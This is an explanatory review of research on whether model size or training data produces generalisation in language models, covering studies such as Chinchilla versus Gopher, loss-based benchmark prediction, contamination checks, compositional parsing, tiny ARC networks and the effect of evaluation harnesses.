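The largest OPT model did well on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS. The largest OLMo2 model had the highest accuracy of any model on the familiar test, but on the science questions it was 13 points behind an OPT model less than a tenth of its size. Within the OLMo2 family, accuracy on the familiar test predicted performance on the unfamiliar tests better than size did, since the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one on the familiar test and on all seven unfamiliar ones.

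Scores on different unfamiliar tests might rise together just because the model is getting better at the familiar task. The researchers removed this effect with partial correlations. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and, for each unfamiliar test, fitted a curve to predict the model's score from its score on the familiar task. They then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If the curves predict 65% on one test and 55% on another, and the model gets 68% and 52%, the differences are +3 and −3 points. A positive partial correlation between two tests means that a model that does better than predicted on one tends to do better than predicted on the other.

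The partial correlations between tests showed no overall pattern. The same two tests could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not get stronger with model size, and neither training dataset gave a clearer result. The OPT models' scores also fluctuated during fine-tuning, while OLMo2's were fairly steady.

After removing the influence of familiar performance, the researchers found no further ability to generalise that showed up consistently across unfamiliar tests. This isn't evidence that familiar performance doesn't carry over. They removed its influence because they expected it to matter. The finding is a problem for anyone who wants a single test of generalisation, including people who trust only unfamiliar tasks.

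Some of the disorder may be noise. Many scores were close to 50%, and when a model is guessing, the residual variation in its scores can't correlate stably with anything. The study used only three fine-tuning runs per setting and covered a single task, and its checks for test items in the pretraining data were mostly inconclusive. I expect clearer patterns from models that can do all seven tests reasonably well, but this needs to be checked.

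### Choosing better text to predict

If loss on familiar text is an unreliable guide, a developer can measure loss on other text. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for text on which loss predicts scores on 16 benchmarks in six areas, including basic mathematics, code generation and reasoning.

Sun and colleagues started from the benchmark questions. One language model extracted the concepts and kinds of reasoning that each question needs. A search tool then found related passages in a large collection of web text, and a second model discarded the irrelevant ones. The first model rewrote the rest into new explanations, problems and solutions, producing about 86,000 texts. For each area, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the average benchmark score from the loss on these texts.

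The curves fitted models from several companies well, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points overall and under 3 for general knowledge. The error was more than 8 points when the loss was measured on the benchmark questions with the answers filled in, and about 5 when it was measured on the retrieved passages before rewriting. So loss on varied text about the same ideas predicted the benchmark scores better than loss on the benchmark's own wording.

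Sun and colleagues also trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. Familiar loss changed abruptly at that point, so its earlier relation to benchmark scores no longer held. The relation between the new loss and the scores stayed the same. Familiar loss also failed to predict the scores of three models with different designs and data mixtures.

This matters a great deal when comparing models from different companies, because their training data differ. But the texts are less independent than "out-of-distribution" suggests. Sun and colleagues built them from the benchmarks whose scores they wanted to predict, and the passages come from web text that many models have probably trained on. They also acknowledge that models split text into different tokens, which makes losses per token hard to compare. Their results show how to predict scores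 on known kinds of task, but it is an open question whether the method works for tasks nobody has thought of.

Researchers can also predict benchmark scores directly from training computation, without using the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for thousands of models and estimated, for each level of pretraining computation, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the estimate from one period remained accurate for models released in the next, but in mathematics, later models exceeded it.

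Scores for base models tracked training computation much less closely, and base models trained with more computation often scored lower than those trained with less. Scale therefore seems to predict the performance developers can get from a model better than its performance straight after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues call their tests on later models "out-of-distribution", but these tests used new models on the same benchmarks.

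### When to rely on familiar loss

It makes most sense to rely on loss on familiar text when the models being compared share their training data, nobody chose the test with those models in mind, and the cues that worked in training still work on the test. A school choosing a model for arithmetic problems about rainfall, or problems written like text messages, is in roughly this position and can reasonably pick the model that does best on ordinary shopping problems.

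A small improvement in accuracy per step may help more on longer problems. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will solve about 82% of ten-step problems. At 99% per step, it will solve about 90%. This assumes that the tenth step is no harder than the first, which the school would have to check.

A low loss on ordinary problems gives no reason to expect that a model will solve problems in which "altogether" usually means subtraction, unless its training text contained enough exceptions. It is also of little help in predicting how the model will do on problems a teacher writes specifically to catch it out. In both cases, the school needs to test the model on more than one set of such problems, because a good result on one set may not hold for the next. If the school is choosing between models from different companies, it should compare them on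 the same new problems and ignore the losses that each company measured on its own text.

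## Whether size or training data produces the generalisation

Developers usually train larger models on more text. When a larger model passes a test that a smaller one failed, the extra parameters may be the reason, or the extra text may have contained something like the test. Suppose a company trains a small model on arithmetic textbooks, then trains a model ten times as large on the same textbooks plus millions of posts from homework forums. The larger model can solve sums written like text messages and the smaller one can't. Students on forums write like that, so the larger model had already seen such wording in training, and its success doesn't show that it can generalise to new wording.

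To separate the effects of size and training data, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed, which usually means training their own models. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories, explains that it trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch because its earlier results came from open models, whose varied training documents could confound the findings.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

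The best-known comparison is between two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about as much text as most large models of the time. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted scaling laws to more than 400 smaller training runs and concluded that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. They then used Gopher's computing budget to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text.

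| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), no examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |

Gopher performed worse than Chinchilla even though it had more parameters and used about the same amount of training computation. This doesn't show that size is useless, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 280 billion parameters, like Gopher, should be trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take 17 times as much computation as Gopher used.

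The comparison is also imperfect because the two models were trained on the same collection of text in slightly different proportions, and Chinchilla used a newer training algorithm. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was also more likely to include test material. The researchers therefore put less weight on tests of text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a concern.

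Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. College mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments were four of these eight. We would expect this if training on more text mainly added knowledge and did less to improve formal reasoning. But eight exceptions are too few to establish that, and they also include detecting dark humour, which doesn't test formal reasoning.

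Parameter counts have since become even less informative. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. Two models of the same size may therefore have trained on very different amounts of text.

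### The same loss from different text

Chinchilla and Gopher differed mainly in how much text they trained on. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also studied the kind of text. They started from the straight lines that Miller and colleagues had found for image classifiers, and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. Models trained in the same way fell on a smooth curve, with better models further along it. They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training.

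Changing the training text moved the curve a great deal. The number of parameters, the training settings and the length of text a model could process at once had almost no effect on it. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, made little difference.

The following models all have 417 million parameters and the same design, and each was trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a broader collection of web pages, and Pile UC is a mixture of sources without copyrighted material.

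| Training text | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average loss on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Pile UC | 3.41 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the benchmarks. The third predicts general text best but does worse on the benchmarks than the first. So comparing losses can mislead when the models were trained on different texts, even if every loss is measured on the same test text.

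Most of the gap between the first two models comes from MMLU. On the other four benchmarks their average losses are 4.49 and 4.65, and the C4 model is slightly better on two of them. Educational pages presumably cover much of the material in exams, so the gap looks more like a difference in coverage than in general ability.

If two of these models were trained on the same text and reached the same loss, knowing their sizes adds almost nothing to a prediction of their benchmark losses. This may not hold for much larger models, since those that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained for their main comparisons had only about 420 million parameters. A lower loss on right answers also doesn't always mean more right answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the loss of one Mamba model followed the curve closely although the model never did better than chance.

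### Learning a rule from varied examples

These benchmarks contain many kinds of question, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a rule or has only seen similar questions before. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) used a task with only two rules. A prompt might be "fig oak fig pen cup". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the model should complete the second group with "pen". After "fig oak oak pen cup", which starts with the pattern ABB, it should answer "cup". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

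The researchers trained transformers of the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model and varied the vocabulary from 50 tokens to 10,000. Each model in this comparison trained on two million prompts, so the variety changed without changing the number of examples. The model's size barely changed, from about 86 million parameters with 100 tokens to 94 million with 10,000.

They also examined how the models solved the task. For each rule, they recorded the model's average internal activity at the third token. They then took the activity on a new prompt, subtracted one rule's average and added the other's. If the model represents the rule separately from the particular tokens, it should now give the answer that the other rule requires. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens.

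When the models first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens and 5% with 100, but close to 100% with 500 or more. Adding rules also raised the flip rate, which was 95% for a model trained on ten rules with 100 tokens. The models with 50 or 100 tokens also developed high flip rates if training continued long after they had solved the task, so more computation could partly make up for a lack of variety.

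In another experiment, Li and Webb tested the models on unfamiliar cases. During training, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B. If every token is restricted this way, a model can solve the task by remembering the third token's role, without comparing that token with the first two. At test time, Li and Webb swapped the two groups, so this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Vocabulary | Roles in training | Familiar test | Test with roles reversed |
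|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | Any token could fill either role | Passed | Passed |
| 100 tokens | Every token had a fixed role | Passed | Failed |
| Larger | Every token had a fixed role | Passed | Passed |

The model therefore failed only when the vocabulary was small and its tokens also had fixed roles. Gwern's argument about memorising sums may explain this. Remembering the roles of 100 tokens is easy, but with thousands of tokens it may be easier to learn to compare them.

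This experiment shows that variety can lead a model to generalise without any increase in size, but it doesn't show how much size matters, because the researchers never varied size on its own. They did train a much simpler network with 17 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the transformer, and with 10,000 tokens it also passed the reversed test. A small network is evidently large enough to learn two simple rules, but web text contains far more rules.

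*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions by combining several facts without writing out the steps. The models could learn to do this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

### How familiar the test material is

Researchers can also study the effect of training data without training a model, by counting how often the terms in a test question appear in the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for numbers in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth in the training text than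 when it was among the least frequent tenth. For addition, where it got 88% right overall, the gap was 17 points.

A model that had learned the ordinary method of multiplication should do about equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between them. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in its training data, so the model had seen them before. Some of the overall gap between common and rare numbers may reflect difficulty instead of frequency, because the most common numbers are often small or round, and people also find it easier to multiply by 10 than by 87.

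The researchers also replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from the examples. This is close to the test with an invented operation that nostalgebraist had wanted for GPT-3. With 16 examples, GPT-J answered 26% of these additions correctly, compared with 89% when the question contained "plus". Going from two examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 8% to 26%, but mostly on frequent numbers, so the gap between frequent and rare numbers widened from 18 points to 39.

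Razeghi and colleagues also found large gaps in models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues reported a similar dependence on frequency in models that work with images. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of training examples containing it. If ten times as many pictures of a rare bird raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, reaching 80% would take a further hundredfold increase.

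Another check is to write new questions that closely resemble those of an old benchmark. In 2024 researchers did this with GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems modelled on the widely used GSM8k. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models scored only slightly lower, so memorised answers can't explain much of their success.

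However, the new problems were designed to be of the same kind as the old ones, so the strongest models were solving new cases of a familiar task. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with reworded puzzles suggested that preparing a model for a benchmark can help it answer new questions of the same kind but be of little use for other kinds.

### What size adds when the text stays the same

Defenders of size can reply that varied text helps only a model large enough to learn from it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula supports them, because more text reduces only the term B/D^β and not A/N^α, the loss from having too few parameters. For a model with the best balance of parameters and text, their fit makes B/D^β about 1.17 times A/N^α, so the loss is 2.17 × A/N^α above the minimum E. A smaller model has a larger A/N^α, which remains even with unlimited text. With α at about 0.34, that term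 alone exceeds the larger model's 2.17 × A/N^α if the smaller model has less than roughly a tenth of the parameters, so it can never catch up. More text can therefore make up for a fourfold difference in size, as it did for Chinchilla, but not for a hundredfold one.

This assumes that the formula still holds with unlimited text, which nobody can check. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a similar argument and test it by varying model size while keeping the data fixed. They trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same public collection of text, using up to 210 billion tokens. They added examples of two artificial tasks that the text was unlikely to contain already.

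Both tasks used 100 tokens chosen at random. In one, the tokens had a hidden order and the model had to compare two of them. In the other, each token stood for a number and the model had to add two of these numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, of which half were used for training and half for testing. The researchers varied how often the examples appeared, from about a thousand in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches.

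Larger models learned the comparison task from much rarer examples than smaller models did, and also answered pairs they had never seen. In the clock task, only larger models went beyond memorising the training pairs, and only when the examples were frequent enough.

To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network that can hold a limited number of features, the patterns it uses to make predictions. The network keeps the features that reduce its average loss the most, so a feature's value is its importance to a task multiplied by how often the task occurs. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each needs four features with importance 8, 4, 2 and 1. The values are 7.2, 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 for the common task, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for four features learns only the common task, although it could learn the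 rare one if trained on that task alone. A network with room for eight learns both.

Changing the data can have some of the same effect. If the rare task made up 30% of the data, its most important feature would have a value of 2.4 and rank among the top four. The researchers suggest that including more examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. But a developer can do this only for tasks that somebody has thought of.

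Small models also forget rare tasks between examples. An example of the rare task changes the parameters slightly, and in a small model the ordinary text that follows undoes the change. In a larger model, learning from ordinary text interferes less with the rare task, so the effects of successive examples add up. Consistent with this explanation, models learned less when the same number of examples came in occasional large groups than when they came steadily, a few at a time.

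This is good evidence that size itself can produce an ability, rather than just coinciding with more training text. The ability is limited, because the test pairs came from the same task as the training pairs. The models generalised in distribution, to new cases of something rare. The experiment suggests that a larger model will have learned more of the unusual things in its training text, so fewer tests would be unfamiliar to it, but it doesn't show that the model can do a task that was absent from the text.

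Extra parameters also stop helping once a model has learned what it can from the data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on a fixed set of facts, including 310,116 from a real database. They then tested the models on missing facts that could be worked out from the others, as two facts about fathers can identify someone's grandfather. After long training, the data determined the best accuracy any model could reach. A model of moderate size reached it, and larger ones could only match it. With too much training, the larger models sometimes did worse because they overfitted. Web text is far richer than this database, so extra parameters may keep helping up to a very large size in models trained on it.

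The strongest recent evidence that size helps with misleading cases comes from models trained on trillions of tokens. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 3 models through pretraining and gave them prompts in which a tempting pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the solved sums happen to have the answers 1, 2 and 3, so a model that continues the pattern answers 4 to the next sum, when the correct answer is 8. In another, the examples label favourable reviews as negative and unfavourable ones as positive, and the model has to do the same.

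The model with 32 billion parameters did the actual task more often than the one with 7 billion, which sometimes followed the misleading pattern throughout training. But the larger model was unstable. On the test with successive answers, its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady, so neither those scores nor its size would have revealed the collapse.

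Wen and colleagues think that general methods compete with shallow ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the text it has just trained on may determine which prevails. They report making the model's behaviour more stable by choosing its training text. Larger models were also somewhat more consistent across datasets. Their checkpoints that avoided the misleading pattern on one dataset were more likely to avoid it on another, though the correlation was usually low.

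These swings can affect what a model learns later. The researchers picked a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens into training that did well on their tests, and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same further training in mathematics and then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, although both had the same number of parameters and the later one had trained on more text.

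## What it shows when a small tuned system wins

Large models sometimes lose to tuned systems thousands of times smaller. This is surprising if extra parameters help a model learn rarer things, because we might then expect the large model to win at almost any task. There are three possible explanations for such a loss. One is that the large model can't generalise, and people who distrust scale often take the loss as proof of this.

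When a small tuned system beats a large model, the large model may lack the ability the task requires. Or it may have the ability but not show it, because the testers used a poor prompt or left out tools or examples that would have helped. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it has. A third possibility is that the small system learned a shortcut that works on this test and fails elsewhere.

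Two further experiments help tell these apart. One adapts the large model to the task as thoroughly as the small one. The other changes the test so that likely shortcuts stop working.

| Explanation | If the large model gets the same adaptation | If shortcuts stop working |
|---|---|---|
| The large model lacks the ability | It stays behind | The small system stays ahead |
| Nobody elicited the ability | It catches up | Both do well |
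| The small system uses a shortcut | It may stay behind on the original test | The small system falls back sharply |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If the large model catches up after training, the training may have taught it a new ability or brought out one it already had. The model almost certainly had the ability already if a reworded prompt closes the gap, but we can't tell whether it did if closing the gap takes 100,000 training examples.

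### New combinations of familiar parts

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) studied models that turn English sentences into formal queries a computer can run. If the question is which river flows through a place, for example, the query has to select things that are rivers and traverse that place. The tests combined familiar words and query parts in new ways, or required longer queries than those in training.

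They fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion. They also prompted PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters with solved examples, which a search program chose for their similarity to each question. An answer counted as correct only if the whole query was right. The figures below are percentages, and where a test has three versions, I give their average.

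| Test | T5, 60 million, tuned | T5, 11 billion, tuned | PaLM, 62 billion, tuned | PaLM, 8 billion, prompted | PaLM, 540 billion, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS (new sentence structures) | 88.7 | 89.8 | 93.6 | 32.1 | 58.8 |
| CFQ (film questions, new combinations) | 27.8 | 36.7 | 53.4 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| GeoQuery (geography, new combinations) | 68.3 | 67.6 | 72.7 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| GeoQuery (longer queries) | 40.3 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
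| SMCalFlow-CS (calendar requests that need a staff directory) | 58.6 | 59.2 | 51.1 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

Among the tuned T5 models, 180 times more parameters made almost no difference except on CFQ. Prompted models improved steadily with size, but from a low starting point. The smallest tuned model beat the largest prompted one, PaLM, on 14 of the 15 tests of new combinations or greater length, although PaLM had 9,000 times as many parameters. The exception was the GeoQuery test with longer queries.

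However, T5 saw far more examples than PaLM. It trained on about 96,000 for CFQ, 24,000 for COGS and 21,000 for the calendar requests, while PaLM's prompts could fit roughly 12 to 15, 54 and 22. GeoQuery had only 440 training examples, and PaLM saw between 43 and 59 of them for each question. T5's lead was narrow or absent on GeoQuery, so much of its advantage elsewhere probably came from seeing more examples.

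PaLM also had trouble with the notation. On COGS sentences with familiar structures, it got 77% right, while the small T5 model got 100%. So most of T5's 30-point lead on new structures was already present on familiar ones. PaLM often confused the ways COGS writes "a boy", "the boy" and "James", which the tuned models had learned to distinguish.

There is direct evidence that PaLM scored low partly because of the examples in its prompts. Given a request to schedule a meeting with "my manager", the search program tends to pick an example about scheduling a meeting with Alex. An example asking who the manager is would be more useful, because its query shows how to look a manager up. When Qiu and colleagues chose examples by comparing them with the correct answer, the largest model's score on the calendar requests rose from 11.7% to 45.6%. On a harder version, with only eight training examples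 that combined the calendar with the directory, it rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, higher than any tuned model's score. Nobody could choose examples this way in practice, and the choice gives the model a hint about the answer. But the model's parameters didn't change, so the low scores can't have been the limit of what it could do.

Fine-tuning can hide ability too. In prompt tuning, developers keep the model's parameters fixed and train only a sequence of 100 artificial tokens placed before each question. With prompt tuning, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model averaged 81.2% on new combinations in GeoQuery, compared with 67.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Neither method was better on both tasks, since prompt tuning scored only 23.6% on the calendar requests, against 59.2% for fine-tuning.

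The large tuned models also took shortcuts. When asked which river flows through a place, the 11-billion-parameter T5 model wrote a query for rivers located there. The training data paired "river" with the "located in" relation 51 times and with the "traverse" relation four times. In 72% of its errors on that test, the model chose a three-token sequence that was more common in training than the right one. When asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", it created an event called "Team Meeting", while the smallest model correctly looked up the team's members.

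These results are good evidence against assuming that a bigger model, fine-tuned in the usual way, will be better at combining familiar parts, but much weaker evidence that PaLM could not combine them. Qiu and colleagues trained each model only once per test and chose the training settings using smaller models, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

We can also use the data to measure how much of its ordinary accuracy a model loses when the combinations are new. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (2022) found that for prompted models, this relative loss tends to shrink as the models get larger. The GeoQuery results fit that pattern. When the test moved from ordinary questions to longer queries, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model lost 54% of its accuracy and the 540-billion-parameter one lost 33%. The smallest tuned T5 model lost 56%.

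Better prompts soon raised the scores of large models as well. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) refines least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. The original method had already reached 99.7% on SCAN, a widely used test of compositional generalisation. For more realistic queries, the refined version has the model analyse the sentence's grammar first, then uses that analysis to choose examples. It was competitive with earlier approaches and drew its examples from less than 0.1% of the training data. We would expect this result if the earlier prompts had failed to elicit the ability, but the decomposition procedure also handles part of the task that the model would otherwise have to do.

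### The same models, tuned and prompted

Unequal comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. By 2023, several studies had concluded that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning, because large prompted models handled misleading test sentences that small tuned models got wrong. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that most of these studies had compared a prompted model such as GPT-3 with a tuned one about a five-hundredth of its size. The difference might therefore come from size rather than the method.

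They therefore used the same seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both methods, and gave each method 16 examples in the main comparison. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test was the part of HANS in which two sentences share most of their words but one often doesn't follow from the other. This table shows how many percentage points the tuned models were ahead of (+) or behind (−) the prompted ones on HANS, after adaptation on the RTE dataset.

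| Tuned model | Against the prompted 30-billion model | Against a prompted model of its own size |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −11 | 0 |
| 6.7 billion | +2 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +3 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | −2 |

Fine-tuned models generalised as well as prompted models of the same size or better, apart from a small and statistically insignificant deficit at 30 billion parameters. Comparing only the smallest tuned model with the largest prompted one would have suggested that fine-tuning harms generalisation. The results varied a great deal with the choice of examples, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude only that the two methods generalise similarly. On a third dataset, which tested paraphrase recognition, few models of any size did better than always giving the most common answer.

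The experiment also shows how reliance on a shortcut can appear in accuracy scores. As the smallest models trained on more examples, their accuracy rose on familiar sentences but stayed low on HANS. The larger models improved on both.

Some smaller models did generalise at certain points during fine-tuning, but choosing versions by their accuracy on familiar data missed the ones that generalised. Teney and colleagues' experiments showed the same problem. Fifty randomly chosen HANS examples were enough to find these versions. In one 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on those 50 examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the full HANS test.

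### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

In 2025, two very small networks beat several leading language models on Chollet's grid puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters, and credited its success to a design inspired by the brain. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. TRM starts with a draft answer and internal working, then repeatedly updates the working and uses it to improve the answer, for up to 16 rounds.

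| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters as TRM but solved about a third as many of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. However, Grok 4, which is even larger, did much better than both small networks, so the results do not support the claim that tiny networks have overtaken large models in general.

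The comparison in the table is also not fully direct, because the small networks' scores are for the public puzzles, while the 34.5% that Chollet and colleagues report for o3-mini is for a hidden set. When the ARC Prize team ran HRM on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it got 32%, slightly below o3-mini. It got 2% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores under 5% as meaningful.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize reports tests that changed one part of HRM at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM, so the brain-inspired design explained little of HRM's performance. Repeatedly revising answers mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight rounds instead of one doubled it. Most of this benefit came from revising during training, and a model trained that way did well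 even with only one attempt at test time.

The most important finding was that most of HRM's performance came from training on the solved examples of the test puzzles, and comparatively little from skills learned on other puzzles. HRM had trained on the solved examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which its developers would test it. The network never saw the answers to the test grids, so this wasn't cheating, and large models also get the solved examples, in their prompts. But HRM could adjust its parameters to each puzzle for hours, using up to 1,000 altered copies made by rotating and reflecting the grids or swapping colours. When the team removed the other 560 puzzles and trained only on the 400 test puzzles, accuracy fell from 41% to 31%.

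When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives a grid and an identification number but not the puzzle's solved examples. It must learn during training which rule the number stands for. TRM works the same way, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the number with a blank or a random one. Anyone with a new puzzle has to train the network again. The paper also reports that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points to TRM's score, and that TRM reached most of its accuracy after the first round of revision.

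A training procedure that finds a puzzle's rule from two or three examples has generalised from them, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense that counting shared words is. HRM's score on hidden puzzles also held up fairly well; the team would have expected about 10% or less from a system that had merely fitted the public ones. These are respectable results by Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little prior knowledge. But the credit belongs to the whole training procedure, including the people who built in the knowledge that rotating a grid or swapping its colours leaves the rule unchanged.

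Other small networks trained in this way do about as well. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched TRM after 90 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports 20% to 34% for CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. The large models in the table did not train on the test puzzles, so their lower scores don't show how well they could have done with the same training.

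For the same reason, we can't conclude from these networks that smaller is better. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made TRM worse at Sudoku, and suspects overfitting, because there were only 1,000 training puzzles. A language model pretrained on trillions of tokens has far more data, so this finding may not apply to it. The small designs are also narrow. TRM was trained separately for each kind of puzzle, and the version that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes. Another version solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus.

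General models have since moved far ahead on these puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 competition. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard with a language model of 176 billion parameters. In that system, several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids and test them on the solved examples, and another step revises the results. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, including extra reinforcement learning, so the model's size doesn't fully explain it. But a small system's win over the large models of 2025 did not predict how large models would perform a year later.

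### One model, several scores

The software through which a model takes a test, often called a harness, can matter as much as the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the harness determines what the model can remember from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history. With these two settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

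In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its parameters. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the rise. The harness also supplies a strategy that the model had not adopted by itself.

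The gap persists in the newest models. Faisal gives these scores on ARC-AGI-3 for late 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. If a small specialist had scored 75% on these games, it would have beaten GPT-6.2 Astra or lost to it by 25 points, depending on the harness. A low score with one harness is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. A high score with a helpful harness is good evidence that the model and harness together have it, but it doesn't show how much of the method the harness provided.

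### When the general model wins

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested GPT-4, which had no special medical training, on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Medicine seemed to suit specialist models because doctors use a great deal of knowledge that is rare in ordinary text. With carefully chosen examples, written-out reasoning and a vote over several attempts, GPT-4 scored above 90% and made about 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, Google's Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 was itself a large language model with further medical training, so the result shows that good prompting can make up for a lack of specialist tuning, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of size.

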